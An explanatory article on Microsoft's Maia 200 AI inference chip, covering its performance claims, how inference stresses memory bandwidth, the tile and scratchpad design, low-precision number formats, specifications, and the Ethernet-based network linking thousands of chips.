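# Microsoft's Maia 200 AI inference chip

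## What Microsoft announced, and what an inference chip does

Maia 200 is a processor that Microsoft designed to run AI models in its own data centers. It is an accelerator, a chip that does the arithmetic of AI models far faster than an ordinary processor can. It specializes in inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. Training, which gives the model its abilities, has different demands. In *Deep dive into the Maia 200 architecture*, Dighe and Levin (2026), two of the chip's engineering leads, call Maia 200 Microsoft's first chip and system optimized specifically for inference.

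Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud and AI business, announced the chip on 26 January 2026 in a Microsoft blog post, *Maia 200*. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chip on a 3-nanometer process, and it has more than 140 billion transistors. Microsoft deployed it first in a data center region near Des Moines, Iowa, and planned to deploy it next in one near Phoenix, Arizona. Guthrie wrote that it would run several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for Microsoft 365 Copilot (the assistant in Microsoft's office software) and Microsoft Foundry (a service on which businesses build AI applications). He also wrote that Microsoft's Superintelligence team, which develops the company's own models, would use it for synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Both are steps in training, but much of the work in them is inference, because a model has to generate large amounts of text.

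*Deep dive into Azure Maia 300 architecture* (Borkar and Dighe, 2026) introduced Maia 300, a successor to Maia 200, on 12 October 2026. Times of Oman (2026) reports, in *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027*, that Maia 200 is the generation in production use and runs services including Copilot.

### Three claims with different baselines

Guthrie's post made three headline claims:

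- Maia 200 has "three times the FP4 performance of the third generation Amazon Trainium". Trainium3 is Amazon's in-house accelerator.
- It has "FP8 performance above Google's seventh generation TPU". The TPU is Google's in-house accelerator, and this generation also goes by the name TPU v7.
- It offers "30% better performance per dollar than the latest generation hardware in our fleet".

The comparisons with Amazon and Google are of peak arithmetic rate, which is how many operations a chip could do each second if nothing slowed it down. Microsoft puts Maia 200's peak at over 10 petaFLOPS (quadrillion operations a second) in FP4, a 4-bit number format, and over 5 in FP8, an 8-bit one. Neither comparison includes price. The 30% claim does, but it compares Maia 200 with Microsoft's own newest hardware, which the post doesn't name. So Microsoft did not claim that Maia 200 is cheaper to run than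 Trainium3 or the TPU.

Microsoft claims that Maia 200 delivers 1.3 times the performance per dollar of hardware in its own fleet, but some of the press reported this as a comparison with competitors. The headline of ITPro's *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator* continued "claiming better performance per dollar than Amazon and Google", although the article described the two arithmetic comparisons correctly. Microsoft's wording may have added to the confusion. Its product page, *Maia 200*, shortens the baseline to "over existing systems", which a reader could easily take to mean everyone's systems. Dighe and Levin keep the narrower wording about Microsoft's fleet. Taken at face value, the claim means that a dollar buys 1.3 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so each token costs about 23% less.

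### How a language model answers a request

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed by training. Text goes in and comes out as tokens, each a word or part of a word. To produce a token, the accelerator takes a list of numbers that represents the text so far and multiplies it by one matrix of weights after another, through dozens of layers. The result is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software uses the scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and starts another pass through the model. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

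Inference has two stages. In prefill, the accelerator processes the prompt. It can handle the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all known at the start. This stage ends with the first token of the answer. In decode, the accelerator generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. Users experience prefill as the wait before the answer starts, and decode as the speed at which the rest appears. *Maia 200*, a 2026 paper by Microsoft engineers Xu, Heddes and colleagues, gives typical service targets of 300 to 4,000 milliseconds for the first token and 20 to 30 milliseconds for each token after that.

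Each new token also depends on all the earlier ones. In each layer, the model compares the new token with a "key" for each earlier token and draws on a matching "value". Recomputing these keys and values on every pass would waste a lot of computation, so the accelerator stores them in the KV cache.

The cache gets large. Xu and colleagues work through the case of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small public model. It has 28 layers, and in each layer it stores keys and values for 4 attention heads of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes a number. Each token of text therefore adds

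2 × 28 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 57,344 bytes

to the cache. A conversation of 16,384 tokens, roughly a long report, needs about 940 MB. The weights that the model uses on each pass take up 14.1 GB.

### Why decode is usually short of data

Suppose one Maia 200 serves a single user of this model, 16,384 tokens into a conversation. To write the next token, the chip has to read all 14.1 GB of weights and the 0.94 GB cache. Its main memory delivers 7 terabytes a second, so this takes at least 2.2 milliseconds.

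The arithmetic takes far less time. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, which together with the comparisons against the cache makes about 21 billion operations. Xu and colleagues give a peak rate of 1,180 trillion operations a second for their test system, using 16-bit numbers. At that rate the arithmetic takes 0.018 milliseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle for more than 99% of the step. Doubling the chip's memory bandwidth would therefore make it nearly twice as fast here, while doubling its arithmetic rate would hardly help.

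Prefill is different because the chip can use each weight many times after reading it. At 16-bit precision, Maia 200 can perform about 169 operations in the time it takes to load one byte. Single-user decode performs one operation per byte of weights. Prefill on a 2,000-token prompt performs 2,000, which exceeds 169, so arithmetic limits its speed. Peddie (2026) makes the same general distinction in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference*, writing that prefill tends to need heavy computation, while decode often waits for data from memory.

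The standard remedy is batching. The chip serves many users together, so that one reading of the weights yields a new token for each of them. This works up to a point. Users share the weights, but each conversation has its own KV cache, and the chip has to read every one of those caches on every step. For Qwen 2.5 7B, with 16,384 tokens in each conversation and with memory and arithmetic both running at their peak rates, the sums come out like this:

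| Conversations in the batch | Data to read per step | Time to read it | Time for the arithmetic | Tokens per second, all users together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 GB | 2.2 ms | 0.02 ms | 460 |
| 32 | 44 GB | 6.3 ms | 0.6 ms | 5,100 |
| 200 | 202 GB | 29 ms | 3.5 ms | 6,900 |

Going from 1 conversation to 32 is a very good trade, because total output rises elevenfold while each user waits about three times as long per token. Going from 32 to 200 adds only a little over a third to the output and makes each user wait more than four times as long, because the caches then account for 93% of the data the chip reads. The batch could not grow much beyond 200, since that many conversations nearly fill the chip's 216 GB of memory and 29 milliseconds per token is at the slow end of the service targets. Even with 200 conversations, reading the data takes about eight times as long as the arithmetic.

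These figures are upper bounds, since no real system runs at its peak rates throughout. Whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits decode also depends on the length of the conversations. With only 1,000 tokens in each, the caches are small enough that arithmetic would become the limit at a batch of around 500. Long documents and long chains of reasoning make memory bandwidth a much more likely limit.

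### Two kinds of memory

The main memory in these calculations is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor in the same package. Maia 200 has 216 GB of it. The processor die also carries SRAM, which is faster but takes up space that could be used for arithmetic units. Maia 200 has 272 MB of SRAM, about 1/800 of its HBM capacity. That is too little to hold even a third of the KV cache for one of the long conversations above, let alone the weights.

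The weights therefore have to come from HBM again on each step, and SRAM holds whatever the chip is using at the moment. Deutscher (2026), in *Microsoft debuts multichiplet Maia 300 inference accelerator*, writes that constantly moving data between computing and memory circuits slows AI chips in general. Dighe and Levin likewise write that inference performance is "often bounded by data movement rather than peak FLOPs". Much of Maia 200's internal design is meant to move less data, or to move it while the arithmetic units are busy.

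### What fewer bits buy

The other way to move less data is to store each number in fewer bits. A weight takes 2 bytes in the 16-bit format BF16, 1 byte in FP8 and half a byte in FP4. Using fewer bits reduces precision. Four bits allow only 16 patterns, which is very coarse for numbers that may differ in size by orders of magnitude. Maia 200 therefore supports formats in which each group of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scaling factor. The factor sets the group's overall scale, and four bits per number give its value within that scale. Including the shared factor, each number takes an average of 4.25 bits.

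Narrow formats speed up the arithmetic as well. According to Dighe and Levin, Maia 200 runs FP4 at twice the rate of FP8 and eight times the rate of BF16. Decode for a single user gains less, because its time goes mainly to reading weights. Converting Qwen's weights from BF16 to scaled FP4 would shrink them from 14.1 GB to about 3.8 GB, so the chip could read them a little under four times as fast. Maia 200's threefold lead over Trainium3 in peak FP4 arithmetic is therefore relevant to prefill and to decode with large batches and short contexts, but it has little bearing on how fast a chip writes a long answer for one user.

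Testing is needed to show whether a model still answers well after such rounding. Dighe and Levin say industry results consistently show that FP4 keeps robust accuracy in inference, but they give no figures. Xu and colleagues say it does so provided that the scaling factors are fine-grained. As a compromise, the hardware can also multiply FP4 weights by FP8 activations (the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer).

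Training needs more precise number formats than inference because it builds a model through many tiny corrections, which a coarse format can round away. The survey *Mixed-Precision Quantization for Language Models* (2025) reports that Maia 100, the predecessor Microsoft announced in 2023, does most training in BF16. A chip that only runs models can give more of its area to circuits for narrow formats. The same survey reports that inference-only accelerators generally get more throughput per watt than those that can also train.

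Large models still need a lot of memory, even in small formats. Xu and colleagues write that the main demand is for frontier models with around a trillion weights. At half a byte each, those weights take 500 GB and would need three Maia 200 chips, before any KV cache, although Microsoft states in a news release that a single chip can "effortlessly" run today's largest models. The network between the chips matters so much because models this large have to be spread over several accelerators.

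### Why Microsoft designs a chip and still buys others

Microsoft's motive is mostly to cut costs. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 Inference Chip to Cut AI Serving Costs* (2026) notes that generating tokens takes up a growing share of what companies spend on AI as services move from trials to everyday use. Xu and colleagues conservatively estimate that AI systems worldwide generate at least 1.2 trillion tokens a day. At that volume, a small saving per token justifies a lot of engineering work.

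Most of the hardware for this work comes from Nvidia, whose graphics processors (GPUs) became the standard AI accelerators. The Straits Times' *Microsoft bets on home-grown AI chip to challenge Nvidia* (2026) reports that Nvidia has held a near-monopoly on training chips and that other companies are now competing for inference. According to Sina Finance's *微软准备在数据中心大规模部署自研芯片 规模达数吉瓦* (2026), Microsoft is betting that a chip tailored to its own data centers can run inference more efficiently and reduce its spending on Nvidia's GPUs.

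There is a reasonable technical argument for the bet. Nvidia has to sell to customers with very different needs, including those who train models, while Microsoft knows which models it will run, for which products, and in which buildings. Microsoft says its main advantage is that it can fit the chip, the model and the application to one another. Designing a chip also costs about the same whether a company builds a thousand or a million of them, so the approach suits hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run cloud data centers at the largest scale. Amazon and Google both started designing their own chips before Microsoft did.

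Microsoft still needs other suppliers. ITPro describes the Maia family as a supplement to chips from Nvidia and AMD, the other large maker of GPUs. Microsoft still has models to train, and inference jobs vary. Dighe and Levin distinguish interactive assistants, which need quick replies, from bulk summarization, which needs low-cost throughput, and from long reasoning tasks, which need sustained speed over long contexts. They therefore argue for a mix of hardware. Microsoft accordingly built Maia 200 to the same rack and power standards as its GPU systems, and its engineers can schedule work on both with the same tools.

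A specialized chip is also riskier than a general one because its designers have to guess, years ahead, what models will look like when it arrives. Xu and colleagues say they avoided over-specializing Maia 200, but GPUs remain the safer choice for anything they failed to foresee. Sina Finance reported that Nvidia's GPUs still handled most of Microsoft's inference in October 2026, nine months after the announcement.

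## How the chip computes and moves data

The computing part of Maia 200 consists of four clusters, each with nine or ten copies of a small processor that Microsoft calls a tile. Xu and colleagues describe how these parts work, as do Dighe and Levin. Microsoft added some detail in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design, and ServeTheHome reported the talk live in *Microsoft’s Maia 200 AI Accelerator at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

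### The tile

Each tile has five main parts:

- The tensor unit multiplies matrices. It does nearly all of the arithmetic, but it can carry out only a fixed set of operations.
- The vector processor runs ordinary programs, written in C or C++, on lists of numbers. It does the work that isn't matrix multiplication, such as turning attention scores into proportions that add up to one (the "softmax" step).
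- The tile SRAM holds the numbers that these two units are working on.
- The data-movement engine copies data into and out of the tile SRAM. The usual name for such a circuit is a DMA engine, for "direct memory access".
- The control processor queues instructions for the other parts.

On each clock cycle, the tensor unit can take a block of 32 × 64 FP4 numbers from each of two matrices and multiply the blocks together. This gives a 32 × 32 block of results, each the sum of 64 products, so the unit performs 32 × 32 × 64 = 65,536 multiplications and as many additions. At 2 GHz (two billion cycles a second), this comes to 262 trillion operations a second, or 262 TFLOPS. The vector processor is far slower, at about 3 TFLOPS on 16-bit numbers.

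With wider number formats, the tensor unit takes in smaller blocks. The peak rates for the whole chip in this table are Microsoft's, as Shrout (2026), in *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon*, a sponsored report, lists them:

| Format | Block from each matrix | Multiply-adds per cycle, one tile | Peak rate, whole chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 32 × 64 | 65,536 | 10,145 TFLOPS |
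| FP8 | 32 × 32 | 32,768 | 5,072 TFLOPS |
| BF16 | 32 × 8 | 8,192 | 1,268 TFLOPS |

All three peaks match 36 tiles running at 2.15 GHz. In FP4, for example, 36 × 65,536 × 2 × 2.15 billion is 10,145 trillion operations per second. Xu and colleagues ran their tests with nine tiles enabled in each cluster, so 36 is probably the normal number and the tenth tile in each cluster is probably a spare. Defects are hard to avoid on a large die, and Dighe and Levin write that the design includes redundant tiles and SRAM so that Microsoft can use more of the chips it makes.

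In FP4 or FP8, each tensor unit takes in 1,024 bytes per cycle from each of the two matrices it multiplies. Across 36 tiles at 2 GHz, that is about 147 terabytes a second, but HBM, the main memory, delivers only 7. To keep the tensor units busy, the chip has to feed them each byte it reads from HBM about 21 times, and most of the rest of its design supports this reuse.

Xu and colleagues give each tile 3 MiB (about 3 million bytes) of SRAM for the tensor unit's inputs and outputs. They say this is enough for more than 700 cycles of work, or about a third of a microsecond at 2 GHz. They chose the size using Little's law, a result from queueing theory. By this law, the buffer must hold at least as much data as the unit consumes while the next data is on its way.

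### Clusters and the on-chip network

The tiles of a cluster share a larger memory, the cluster SRAM. In its report on a paper that Microsoft presented in February 2026, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis divides the chip's 272 MB of SRAM into 80 MB of tile SRAM and 192 MB of cluster SRAM, which is 48 MB per cluster. The tile figure is hard to reconcile with 3 MiB per tile, which would total at least 108 MiB. The two papers' figures may cover different memories, since Xu and colleagues also mention a separate tile memory that the tensor unit and vector processor share.

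Within a cluster, a tile can read and write the SRAM of its neighbors directly. When several tiles have each computed part of a sum, they can add up the parts without sending anything to HBM. Larger DMA engines at the cluster level move data between the cluster SRAM and HBM or from one cluster to another. Other DMA engines send data to different chips.

A network on the chip connects the clusters to one another, to the HBM and to the outside links. Dighe and Levin describe it as a mesh, a grid in which messages travel from one junction to the next. The network can copy one piece of data to several clusters at once, which avoids repeated reads from HBM. It carries bulk data and control messages on separate planes, so a short message such as "this block has arrived" doesn't wait behind a large transfer.

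Microsoft can also set clock speeds separately for the clusters, the network and the HBM. Xu and colleagues say this lets Microsoft configure some chips for prefill, with fast arithmetic and memory, and others for decode, with slower arithmetic but fast memory. The arithmetic units are idle for much of decode, so slowing them should save power without slowing decode much.

### One matrix multiplication, step by step

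Each layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, the small model from the earlier calculations, has a matrix of 3,584 × 18,944 weights that expands a token's representation from 3,584 numbers to 18,944. The matrix takes up 68 MB in FP8. Multiplying all the tokens in a 2,048-token prompt by this matrix takes 278 billion operations, or 55 microseconds at the chip's peak FP8 rate.

The chip could divide the work in several ways. Here is one, using the mechanisms that Microsoft describes:

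1. Each cluster takes a quarter of the prompt, 512 tokens. The on-chip network gathers the activations for those tokens into the cluster's SRAM. They take up 1.8 MB.
2. A DMA engine reads a slice of the weight matrix from HBM. All four clusters need the same weights, so the network copies the slice into all four cluster SRAMs.
3. Within each cluster, the tile DMA engines move pieces of the slice into the tile SRAMs. Each tile gets different columns of the matrix.
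4. The tensor unit multiplies a 32 × 32 block of activations by a 32 × 32 block of weights and adds the product to a running total. Each token has 3,584 numbers and the unit gets through 32 of them per cycle, so a finished block of results takes 112 cycles.
5. The vector processor does any further work on the finished block, such as applying a nonlinear function. The results stay in SRAM, where the next matrix multiplication can use them.

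Reading the weights once takes 9.7 microseconds of HBM time. If each of the four clusters read them separately, the reads would take 39 microseconds and use most of the memory bandwidth available during the multiplication. The results take up 78 MB in BF16, or 19 MB per cluster, which fits in the cluster SRAM. Keeping them there avoids writing them to HBM and reading them back, which would take another 22 microseconds.

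At Hot Chips, Microsoft showed a similar sequence for batched matrix multiplications. According to ServeTheHome, the network gathers data while the weights load from HBM, and the output stays in tile SRAM.

Copying weights to every cluster helps much less when the chip is generating text for one user. The chip then processes only one token at a time, so it makes more sense to give each cluster a quarter of the weights and copy the token's activations to every cluster. HBM still has to deliver every weight once per token.

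### Overlapping movement with arithmetic

Maia 200 saves time by running the steps above simultaneously on different pieces of data. It coordinates them with semaphores, which are hardware counters. Each instruction to a DMA engine or computing unit can name up to two semaphores to wait for and up to two to change when it finishes. The instruction starts as soon as the semaphores it is waiting for reach a set value.

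Suppose a program divides part of the tile SRAM into two buffers, A and B. The DMA engine fills A and then raises a semaphore that means "A is full". This starts the tensor unit, which works through A while the DMA engine fills B. When the tensor unit finishes with A, it raises another semaphore that means "A is free" and moves on to B. The DMA engine can now refill A. If either unit is late, the other waits, so the tensor unit never reads a half-filled buffer and the DMA engine never overwrites data still in use.

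With this scheme, a long multiplication takes about as long as the slower of loading and arithmetic, instead of the sum of both. For the 2,048-token example, the total falls from about 65 microseconds to 55. The gain is largest when loading and arithmetic take equally long, since overlapping them then halves the time. For a single user's decode, arithmetic takes under 1% of the time, so overlapping it with loading saves almost nothing. Decode speed then depends on the DMA engines having the next read from HBM ready to start.

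The control processors set all this up in advance. Xu and colleagues describe three levels of control processor, for the tile, the cluster and the whole chip. The processors' programs run slightly ahead of the data and fill the queues of the other units, which then proceed on their own as semaphores reach their thresholds. One instruction can cover a whole matrix multiplication or a whole program on a vector processor, so the control processors don't have to issue a new one every cycle.

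GPUs also overlap data movement and arithmetic. Programmers often do this by assigning some groups of threads (parallel strands of a program) to load data and others to compute. Xu and colleagues argue that circuits dedicated to each job are more efficient than general-purpose threads doing both. This is plausible, since a thread that only copies data uses little of the surrounding hardware, but they don't measure the difference.

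Attention alternates between matrix multiplications, which suit the tensor unit, and softmax, which needs the vector processor. Processing one block of tokens from start to finish would leave each unit idle much of the time. ServeTheHome reports that Microsoft instead interleaves blocks, so the vector processor can work on one while the tensor unit works on another.

Some work is harder to queue in advance. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, or experts, so the chip has to compute which ones before it can send the token. According to Xu and colleagues, a tile's tensor unit scores each expert, its vector processor picks the destinations, and its control processor starts data transfers that it had already prepared except for the addresses. Because this happens within one tile, the handover takes only a few cycles.

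### Software decides where data sits

Most processors use caches, which are small, fast memories that hardware fills automatically with copies of recently used data, on the assumption that the program will soon need that data again. Programmers can ignore the cache and still get reasonable speed.

Maia 200's SRAM is a scratchpad, meaning that data moves in or out only when a program instruction moves it. A compiler (software that translates a program into the chip's instructions) or a human programmer has to choose where each block of data goes. ServeTheHome calls the tile and cluster memories L1 and L2 cache, but Dighe and Levin state explicitly that software manages both.

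Microsoft's name for the overall approach is "software-defined local access", or SDLA. Xu and colleagues define it by two questions. Do the computing units work from one shared memory or from local ones? And does the program that computes also load its own data, or do separate control programs move the data for it? They sort existing designs as follows:

| | Shared memory | Local memories |
|---|---|---|
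| The computing program loads its own data | Ordinary multicore CPUs | GPUs, Cerebras's wafer-sized chips |
| Separate control programs move the data | CPUs with programmable DMA engines | Maia 200, AMD's XDNA, SambaNova's chips |

By this account, Maia 200 belongs to an existing family of chips, though the family's boundaries aren't sharp. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia's recent GPUs have a unit for moving blocks of data under the programmer's control, which brings them closer to the Maia approach.

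A scratchpad suits AI models because their memory accesses are predictable. In a matrix multiplication, the order in which the chip needs the numbers depends only on the sizes of the matrices. Computer scientists call such a program "data oblivious", because its memory accesses don't depend on the values it is processing. Most of a language model works this way, so a compiler can plan nearly all data movement before the program runs. A cache doesn't take advantage of this predictability. During decode, for example, the chip uses each weight and then doesn't need it again until the next token, but a cache that keeps the most recently used data will store the weight anyway and may push out data that the chip is about to need.

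Caches also take up space and use power, because they need extra memory to record which data they hold and circuits to search those records. Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies that put the overhead at 30% to 35% in area and energy, with 10% to 15% more delay on each access. SRAM is also getting larger relative to logic circuits. SemiAnalysis reports figures from the chip designer MediaTek showing that logic circuits shrank by 40% between TSMC's 5-nanometer and 2-nanometer processes, while two common kinds of SRAM cell shrank by only 18% and 2%. Maia 200 uses less than 20% of its area for memory.

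The speedup from this is less clear. Xu and colleagues mention savings of "up to four times", but the figure appears to come from a theoretical bound on how much worse a cache can perform than a perfectly managed scratchpad. Typical programs should lose much less by using a cache. They also cite a study by Marinelli and colleagues, who moved a set of scientific programs from caches to scratchpads by hand and got an average speedup of 13%. Those programs weren't language models and didn't run on Maia. I expect an AI model to gain more than a program with irregular memory accesses, but neither figure establishes that.

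Predictable timing is a more certain benefit. On Maia 200 the program determines where the data is, so the compiler can estimate how long each step will take and schedule the others around it. With caches, the same read can be fast or slow depending on what ran before it. Xu and colleagues report that their speed measurements varied very little when repeated, which they attribute to explicit programming and the absence of caches.

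ServeTheHome writes that getting the best performance requires tuning kernels, the small programs that each carry out one operation, for the chip. In its *Research Note*, NAND Research expects customers to need "non-trivial engineering investment" to arrange their data for Maia's SRAM, and adds that moving such tuned code to other hardware later could require a lot of re-engineering.

Xu and colleagues reply that GPU programmers already do this kind of work. Their example is FlashAttention, a fast method of computing attention that researchers have had to rework for successive generations of GPUs. Xu and colleagues expect compilers to handle most code on Maia 200, and experts they call "ninja programmers" to write the most important kernels by hand.

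This is a fair point about the fastest code, but untuned code on a GPU still gets some help from the cache. On Maia 200, a poor plan for placing data keeps code slow until someone improves the plan or the compiler. The approach therefore suits a company that runs a few models at very large scale better than one that tries a new model every week, though Microsoft's programming tools may narrow this gap.

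### Number formats

Maia 200 stores numbers in one format and computes with them in another. A circuit called the Reshaper, inside each tile's DMA engine, converts between the two as data passes through. It works at "line rate", meaning it converts data as fast as the engine can move it, so the conversion doesn't add a separate step.

FP4 shows why a chip might need both. In one of the two FP4 layouts that the chip supports, a number has one bit for its sign, two for its exponent and one for its fraction. Ignoring the sign, its value can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. Suppose a group of weights includes 0.045, 0.010 and 0.001, with a shared scaling factor of 1/128. Multiplied by 128, these weights become 5.76, 1.28 and 0.128, which round to 6, 1.5 and 0. The chip then treats them as 0.047, 0.012 and 0, with errors of about 4%, 17% and 100%.

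A model can often tolerate rounding to FP4 in its weights, which engineers can round and test before deployment. Activations are harder to round because they change with every prompt, so the chip's mixed mode keeps them in FP8 and uses FP4 only for the weights. Dighe and Levin say that the Reshaper widens narrow formats before the arithmetic. If it widens the FP4 weights to FP8 in this mode, the arithmetic runs at the FP8 rate, and the gain comes entirely from moving less data.

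The Reshaper can also read sparse matrices, in which many of the weights are zero, from a compressed format that stores only 8 or 4 of every 16 numbers. It fills in the zeros on the way to the tensor unit, so the format reduces memory traffic but the chip still multiplies by the zeros. The chip supports a 6-bit format, FP6, which runs no faster than FP8 but uses less energy.

The chip is weak in BF16, which it computes at an eighth of the FP4 rate. Multiplying the 2,048-token prompt by the example matrix would take at least 219 microseconds in BF16, compared with 55 in FP8 and 27 in FP4. The low BF16 rate makes the chip a poor choice for training a large model, and Shrout writes that Microsoft did not design it as a general-purpose training platform. It also makes prefill slow for any model that loses too much quality in FP8. NAND Research warns that teams who need BF16 for this reason may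 have to use more expensive GPUs.

BF16 slows decode less when memory bandwidth is the limit. In that case, the chip can run an occasional precision-sensitive layer in BF16 with little loss of speed, provided that most of the model uses narrower formats.

Xu and colleagues state that the tensor units support BF16, and their figures for those units account for the chip's entire listed BF16 rate of 1,268 TFLOPS. NAND Research attributes this rate to the vector units, but 36 of them at 3 TFLOPS each would reach only about 110 TFLOPS. The vector units also handle 32-bit numbers, at half their 16-bit rate. Xu and colleagues list no 64-bit floating-point format, which rules out many scientific simulations.

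### The full specifications

These are the best-supported figures for one Maia 200:

| Feature | Figure |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing process | TSMC N3P, a 3-nanometer process |
| Transistors | More than 140 billion |
| Die area | About 820 mm² |
| Computing units | 4 clusters of 9 or 10 tiles |
| Peak arithmetic | 10,145 TFLOPS in FP4, 5,072 in FP8, 1,268 in BF16 |
| Main memory | 216 GB of HBM3e in six stacks, 7 TB/s |
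| SRAM | 272 MB, 80 TB/s |
| Links to other chips | 1.4 TB/s in each direction |
| Thermal design power | 750 W |

The SRAM bandwidth figure comes from Shrout, who doesn't say which reads it counts. It is lower than the 147 TB/s that the tensor units can take in from both matrices, but it fits the reads from one matrix, since 36 tiles reading 1,024 bytes per cycle at 2.15 GHz would need 79 TB/s. The figure may therefore cover only one matrix, though that is a guess from the arithmetic.

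The Maia 200 has more than 140 billion transistors, according to Microsoft, which gives this figure in both Guthrie's post and the engineering paper. Figures from two other sources are roughly consistent with it. NAND Research gives about 144 billion, and Gülen (2026), in *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 chip to supercharge AI inference*, gives "over 100 billion".

The die area is less certain. Xu and colleagues describe the die as "near reticle-sized" and give its dimensions as 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm². That is exactly the reticle limit, the largest area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so they may have given the dimensions of the limit rather than of the die. NAND Research estimated 836 mm² early in 2026. ServeTheHome's figure of 820 mm² is the best supported, because it comes from Microsoft's presentation and fits the word "near". A small doubt remains because heise online's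 *Microsoft Azure* lists 820 mm² for the older Maia 100, though the two chips may be the same size.

Microsoft's later paper describes 36 to 40 tiles, tested at 2 GHz, which makes NAND Research's early estimates of 96 cores and a 3.1 GHz clock less plausible.

Guthrie, Xu and colleagues, and the Hot Chips report all give a thermal design power of 750 W, which is the amount of heat the cooling system must be able to remove. heise online gives an estimate of 880 W and says it isn't clear whether this includes the memory and network ports. A wider definition could explain the difference. The 750 W figure is much better documented, but Microsoft calls it the power of the "SoC" (system on a chip), so an estimate of a whole server's electricity use would need to include the other components.

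Dividing the FP4 peak by the 750 W power limit gives 13.5 TFLOPS per watt. This figure is achievable only if the chip can sustain its peak rate within that limit, and neither number alone is enough to establish that it can. SemiAnalysis calls Microsoft's claims about arithmetic per watt and per square millimeter "dubious".

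## How thousands of chips are connected

Some models are too large for one Maia 200, and others fit but run too slowly. Llama 3.1 405B, a public model from Meta, is close to both limits. In scaled FP4 its weights take 215 GB, which leaves almost none of the chip's 216 GB for a KV cache. Reading the weights takes 31 milliseconds per token, slightly more than the 20 to 30 that Microsoft's engineers give as a typical target. Four chips that each hold a quarter of the weights can read them in 7.7 milliseconds, but they have to exchange results many times per token.

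### What the chips send one another

*Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey by academics and engineers from Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, estimates how much traffic each way of splitting a model creates.

Tensor parallelism divides each weight matrix among several chips. Each chip computes a partial result for every token, in the form of a list of numbers. The chips then add up their lists in an all-reduce, which leaves every chip with the sum. Llama has 126 layers, and the survey assumes two all-reduces in each, or 252 per token. During decode for one user, each list is only 33 KB, but the next step can't start until the sum is ready. If a token may take 10 to 25 milliseconds and the network may use a tenth of that, each all-reduce has to finish in 4 to 10 microseconds. Prefill needs high bandwidth more than low latency. For 8,192 tokens, each list grows to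 268 MB, and a group of eight chips needs 235 to 470 GB/s per chip to add up the lists in one or two milliseconds.

Expert parallelism spreads the experts of a mixture-of-experts model across chips. In each mixture-of-experts layer, a chip sends each token to the chips that hold the experts chosen for it and later gets the results back. Engineers call this pattern all-to-all because any chip may need to send data to any other. DeepSeek-V3, a public model, uses 8 of 256 experts for each token. By the survey's estimate, a chip handling 512 tokens sends out 59 MB and gets a similar amount back. Finishing both transfers within 0.5 to 1 millisecond requires 117 to 235 GB/s per chip. The load is also uneven, because chips with popular experts receive more tokens than others.

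When an operator runs prefill on some chips and decode on others, moving the KV cache between them creates a third kind of traffic. The 940 MB cache from the earlier Qwen example would take 2.4 milliseconds to move at 400 GB/s. The transfer happens once per request, and users already wait at least 300 milliseconds for the first token, so a short delay does little harm.

### The tray, the rack and the cluster

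Each Maia 200 has 28 Ethernet controllers on the die. Each controller runs at 400 gigabits a second, for a total of 1.4 TB/s in each direction. Putting them on the die saves the cost and power of separate network cards.

The chips sit in trays of four, and 20 of each chip's 28 links run directly to the other three chips on its tray. Two of those chips get seven links each and the third gets six. Microsoft calls the group a Fully Connected Quad. Maia 200's predecessor also used most of its links this way, with nine of its twelve going to three neighbors, according to the reference page *Maia 100*.

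The other eight links go to Ethernet switches, which form four separate networks, or planes. Every chip has two links to each plane. Xu and colleagues at Microsoft describe two tiers of switches. A tier-0 switch has 128 ports, of which 96 serve 48 chips in 12 trays. The other 32 connect to tier-1 switches, which connect the tier-0 switches to one another. With 128 groups of 48 chips, the system reaches 6,144 chips. ServeTheHome reports that Microsoft's slide shows 128 racks, so each group fills one rack.

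A tier-0 switch therefore has three times as much bandwidth toward its chips as toward the rest of the cluster. Network engineers call this 3:1 oversubscription. If every chip in a rack sends data to other racks at once, each gets a third of its switched bandwidth:

| Destination | Route | Peak rate per chip, each way |
|---|---|---|
| The 3 other chips on the tray | Direct links | 1,000 GB/s in total |
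| The 44 other chips in the rack | One tier-0 switch | 400 GB/s |
| Chips in other racks | Tier 0, tier 1, tier 0 | 400 GB/s, or 133 if all chips send at once |

Oversubscription greatly reduces the number of switches needed. By these figures, the full system needs 160 switches per plane, or 640 in all. Without oversubscription, the same two tiers could connect only 4,096 chips and would need 768 switches, or 80% more per chip. The direct links save even more equipment, since the chips would take up 3.5 times as many switch ports if all 28 links went to switches. Xu and colleagues say the network accounts for less than 20% of the system's cost.

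### The AI Transport Layer

A Maia program can send data straight into another chip's SRAM or HBM. The receiving chip first sends a short message with the address where the data should go. The sending chip waits for this message and for a semaphore showing that the data is ready, then writes to that address. When the data has arrived, both chips raise semaphores, which can start the next piece of work. The original stays in the sender's memory during the transfer, so the network controller can fetch any lost part again and doesn't need its own buffer, which helps keep the controller small.

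Microsoft's AI Transport Layer (ATL) is the protocol for sending data between chips. It splits each message into packets in the standard Ethernet and internet formats, so ordinary switches can forward them, and it encrypts the packets end to end.

Ethernet switches usually keep all the packets of one transfer on one path. Two large transfers can then end up on the same link while other links are idle. ATL avoids this by packet spraying. It varies a number in the packet header that switches use to choose a path, so successive packets take different routes. It also reuses numbers that recently led to good paths. Packets may arrive in any order, and both ends track which ones have arrived. If one is missing, the sender resends only that packet, whereas an older method also resends every packet after it.

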